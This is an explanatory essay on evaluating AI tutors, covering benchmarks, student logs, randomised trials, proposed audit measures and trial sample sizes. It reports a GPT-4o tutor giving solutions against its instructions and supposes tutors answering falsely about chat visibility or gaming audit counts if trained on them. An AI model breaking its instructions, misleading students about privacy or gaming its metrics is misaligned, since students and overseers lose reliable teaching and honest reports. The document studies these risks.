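The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the 2025 tutor first picked the student's likely misconceptions from a list that instructors wrote. An AI judge rated the feedback on MRBench's eight dimensions. It also compared each student's next submission with the feedback to estimate how many of the tutor's sentences the student acted on and how many of the resulting changes were correct.

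The tutors' ratings barely differed. For example, the older one identified the mistake 94% of the time and the newer one 98%. The difference was clearer in the behaviour of students, who acted on 64 to 74% of the older tutor's sentences and 81 to 86% of the newer tutor's across the five assignments.

Students could also rate how helpful the feedback was, and did so for about 38% of submissions. They were more likely to rate it as helpful when they had acted on more of it and when their changes were correct. Most ratings of teaching quality had no clear link with helpfulness, though the rating for giving guidance had a positive one. Niousha and colleagues conclude that what students do with feedback is more closely related to how helpful they find it than ratings of teaching quality are.

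That is true of the individual measures, but neither set predicted much. On a standard measure of fit, the quality ratings improved on a constant guess by 0.48% and the behaviour measures by 0.47%. The behaviour model has the advantage of doing about as well with two measures as the other did with seven, but both left nearly all of the variation in whether students clicked "helpful" unexplained. The two tutors also had different students, a year apart.

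Students' behaviour can also be misleading. When the newer tutor gave away the answer, students applied its feedback correctly 79% of the time, compared with 53% when it didn't, presumably because they copied the answer. Nobody tested what the students could do later on their own.

Researchers can also use logs to check whether a tutor follows its instructions. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 students through a cybersecurity course in which they broke into practice computer systems for credit. A GPT-4o tutor had instructions to guide them with questions and avoid giving answers. Students asked outright for the solution in 3.5% of their 142,526 messages.

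The researchers then read the tutor's final reply in 379 conversations. It advised the student on what to do next in 46.4% of them, broke the problem into steps or explained an idea in 26.9%, and gave a solution in 14.5%. It probed the student's thinking in only 2%, but this may understate how often the tutor probes, because few conversations end on an unanswered question.

The 14.5% isn't the tutor's overall leak rate, because the sample came from popular, straightforward challenges where leaks are easiest to spot. Tompkins and colleagues also think the figure is slightly high, because students who get a solution tend to leave. But it could also be too low, since a tutor that gave a solution away piece by piece over six replies might reveal nothing in the last one.

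These logs couldn't show whether the tutor taught anything, because students chose how much to use it. Those who used it at least twice in a part of the course got about the same grades for that part as those who used it once or never.

### The LearnLM trial

A randomised trial can show which effects the tutor itself caused. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial that the LearnLM team at Google and the maths platform Eedi ran that year in five UK secondary schools. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform intervened.

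The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive hints written in advance and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every LearnLM message. A pupil could therefore get a person in one chat and LearnLM in the next, and the screen looked the same.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor | Guessing |
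|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| At least one right answer after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because pupils faced a new topic without further help. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The estimated probability that LearnLM was better was 93.6%.

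Seventeen qualified teachers read every draft, so the trial didn't test LearnLM alone. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts and nothing harmful, but they still changed about a quarter of what the pupils would have read. Because the source of help changed from chat to chat, the trial also couldn't measure the effect of months with one tutor. Teachers said they had picked up ideas from LearnLM, which may have improved their own chats and narrowed the gap between their results and LearnLM's. The trial had no later test outside the platform, and the two organisations behind the product ran it.

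Trial results can also differ from ratings of how well a tutor teaches. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or unrelated videos to prepare for the GRE, an American test for graduate school. On a new test taken immediately afterwards without help, the AI groups gained 6.15 percentage points more than the video group and about as much as people with human tutors. Some models with poor ratings for teaching still matched the human tutors. The researchers suspect that quick replies helped, because faster tutors in the maths sessions were associated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains. No group did practice questions without a tutor, so an hour of practice might explain much of the gain, and there was no delayed test.

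### Would these tests notice a tutor that feels like an exam?

Benchmarks such as MRBench and MathTutorBench mostly don't detect when a tutor turns every interaction into assessment. Suppose a learner dividing fractions types "I don't get why you flip it" and the tutor replies, "How many halves make one whole?" The tutor marks the learner's answer, asks another question, and continues this way for twenty minutes. It could do well on all eight of MRBench's dimensions because it never gives away the answer, every question is relevant, the next step is always clear, and the tone is polite. The MathTutorBench scoring model would probably rate the tutor's first reply above the two-sentence explanation the learner needed.

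Rating a tutor's tone doesn't help much, because it detects rudeness, and tutors that act like examiners are usually polite. The Berkeley study counted both encouraging and neutral feedback as good, and both tutors scored 100%. Rating single replies also misses how questions add up, and forty in a row may be too many even if each one is fine. A benchmark that covers whole conversations could include a count of the tutor's questions with little extra work.

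Behaviour logs and learning tests could also fail to show that a learner feels examined, because that learner may still fix the code and pass the test. Since practice questions work so well, a tutor that quizzes constantly might even raise scores, at least among learners who stay.

The teachers in the LearnLM trial did notice something like this. Of the edits they made, 44.3% changed the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil, and all five teachers who gave interviews brought the problem up. One described LearnLM asking pupils who already had the answer to dig deeper, and imitated their reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A school that uses the same model without a teacher checking it won't have those edits.

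### Five things to measure

An audit for exam-like tutoring could add these measures to the usual ratings.

| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that demand a checkable answer | Tutor turns asking for something the software will mark, divided by all tutor turns | The share stays high after the learner says they are lost |
| Verdicts on the person | Remarks such as "you're so clever" or "you're weak at fractions", per 100 turns | They appear regularly |
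| Pressure | Learners rate "I felt under pressure" from 1 to 7 | Higher than for a worksheet on the same topic |
| Questions asked | Learner messages that ask why or admit confusion, per hour | A drop when teachers get access to the chats |
| Honesty about visibility | Ask "Can my teacher see this?" under every privacy setting | Any false answer |

One test is to measure what share of a tutor's questions demand a checkable answer. "How many halves make one whole?" counts, but "Which part is confusing?" doesn't. Nobody knows the right share, and at zero students would lose the benefit of retrieval practice, so it makes sense to compare the tutor with good human tutors on the same topic. Telling a student "3/8 isn't right" judges only the work, so it doesn't count against the tutor.

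Learners should use an anonymous survey outside the chat to rate how much pressure they felt. Only a random sample should take it, because a rating after every session would give learners one more question to answer. They should complete it in class time, since only 27 pupils answered the LearnLM survey.

Counts of learners' questions need a baseline from the same course. In the cybersecurity course, 7.8% of messages sought to understand a concept or the challenge, and 3.1% expressed general confusion. Those messages came from university students working on hard technical puzzles, so the rates may differ in other courses.

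Software can test whether a tutor is honest about who can see a student's work, but the test needs many trials. A tutor that answers falsely 3% of the time would still give no false answers in 100 trials about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). So 100 trials without a false answer only show that the rate is probably below 3%, and showing that it is probably below 1% takes about 300. The tester should also vary the wording, since twelve-year-olds will ask the question in different ways.

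An AI can do most of the counting if people check its work. Tompkins and colleagues had two people use 4,000 messages to agree on definitions, then revised the AI's instructions over eight rounds until it agreed with those two people at a kappa of 0.82. They drew every check from the same 1,500 messages, so the AI would probably do a little worse on new ones. An auditor should save a separate set of messages for the final check.

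Developers shouldn't train the tutor on these counts. A tutor rewarded for asking fewer checkable questions could switch to asking "Does that make sense?", and most people say yes to that.

### The trial that would answer the question

An audit can compare tutors, but it can't show whether being watched or graded changes what learners do. Testing that requires randomly assigning learners to four sets of rules for the same tutor.

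| | Practice doesn't count | Practice counts |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | "Your teacher can't read this, and your answers don't count." | "Your teacher can't read this, but your score is 5% of your term mark." |
| Teacher can read the chat | "Your teacher can read this, but your answers don't count." | "Your teacher can read this, and your score is 5% of your term mark." |

Each notice would also mention the exception for danger. Making some chats private but graded would separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of getting a grade. In those chats, the software would score the first attempt at each problem and send only the total to the gradebook. In the groups with readable chats, teachers would have to read some every week, or students would soon stop believing the notice.

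Every pupil in a class should have the same rules, because pupils talk to each other and a teacher who reads half the class's chats will end up teaching everyone differently. For fairness, classes could swap grading rules the next term, after the final test. Chats from a term in which they were private would have to stay private after the swap.

The main outcome should be pupils' scores on a supervised paper test, taken without AI about four weeks after the practice. The test should include some new kinds of problem and some questions that ask for explanations. The researchers should announce this outcome publicly before the trial starts. They should also count how often pupils ask questions, admit confusion, choose hard problems and paste in answers, and ask pupils how much pressure they feel. After a week, they should ask pupils who they think can read their chats. If half the pupils in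 the "private" group believe the teacher is reading their chats, a null result would be weak evidence that privacy makes no difference.

If private chats led to more questions and better scores, that would be a strong case for privacy. If they led to more questions but less practice, with scores unchanged, a school would have to choose between comfort and effort. If pupils did better with chats that teachers could read, and asked just as many questions, much of the worry about teachers reading chats would be misplaced.

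### How many learners it needs

Suppose the true difference between private and readable chats is 0.1 SD on the final test. With n learners in each group, the gap between the two averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/n), measured in SDs. By convention, researchers count a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone produces one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of getting a gap that big, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all:

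0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

So the trial needs about 1,570 learners in each of the two groups, before allowing for classes. Learners in the same class share a teacher and often a level, so scores from 25 classmates give researchers less information than scores from 25 unrelated learners. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes of 25, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many learners.

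| True difference | Learners per group, assigned one by one | Learners per group, assigned by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 7,220 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 1,810 |
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 800 |

Giving learners a test before the trial roughly halves the number needed if it correlates at 0.7 with the final test. Dropout raises the number again. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD in a trial of an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16, but only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the last one. At that rate, a trial would have to start with about 2,270 learners per group to finish with 1,570.

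That trial also lost more pupils from the control group (33.2%) than from the tutor group (27.7%). In the privacy trial, pupils who hate having their chats read might be the ones who drop out, so the researchers should test every pupil they assigned, including those who stopped using the tutor.

The four-way design needs fewer pupils because each one counts in both comparisons. Before allowing for the grouping of pupils in classes, four groups of 785 are enough to measure the effects of visibility and grading. Testing whether grading matters more when a teacher is reading takes four times as many pupils, or 3,140 per group, to detect a difference of the same size.

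This is a big trial, though the NUMI study tested more than 6,000 pupils after a single week. A good start would be a smaller pilot that could detect a 0.2 SD change in the number of questions pupils ask, since what they type may well change more than their scores. The pilot would show whether the larger trial is worth the money.

### Sampling a few unaided tests

Tutors change every few months, and nobody can run a large trial for each new version. The tutor's own log of right and wrong answers is a free but unreliable substitute. In the Turkish experiment with open GPT-4, that log would have looked excellent even though students were learning less.

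A developer could instead test a small random sample of learners. Two weeks after a topic, the software gives each of them four questions from a bank of forty, to answer in class without the tutor. Four questions are too few to judge a person, since someone with an even chance on each would get a score with a standard error of 25 percentage points. But the average over 400 learners has a standard error of at most 2.5 points (50 divided by the square root of 400), which is precise enough to judge the tutor. With 400 learners on each of two versions, the developer would reliably detect a difference of ten points, even if scores varied as widely as possible. Detecting smaller differences would require more learners or combining results from a few months.

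Learners have to be selected at random, because volunteers tend to be more diligent. As in any low-stakes test, some learners will click through questions that don't count. Northcutt and colleagues dropped people who answered too fast or scored below chance, which is reasonable if the developer also reports how many people were dropped from each version.

These checks also take pressure off practice, because the developer can collect data without filling the sessions with markable questions. A learner might do twenty sessions in a term and meet two checks. The results shouldn't go to the teacher or into the tutor's estimate of the learner. If the software actually removes the names, it can show the learner this message first: "These four questions test the tutor. Nobody will see which answers were yours."
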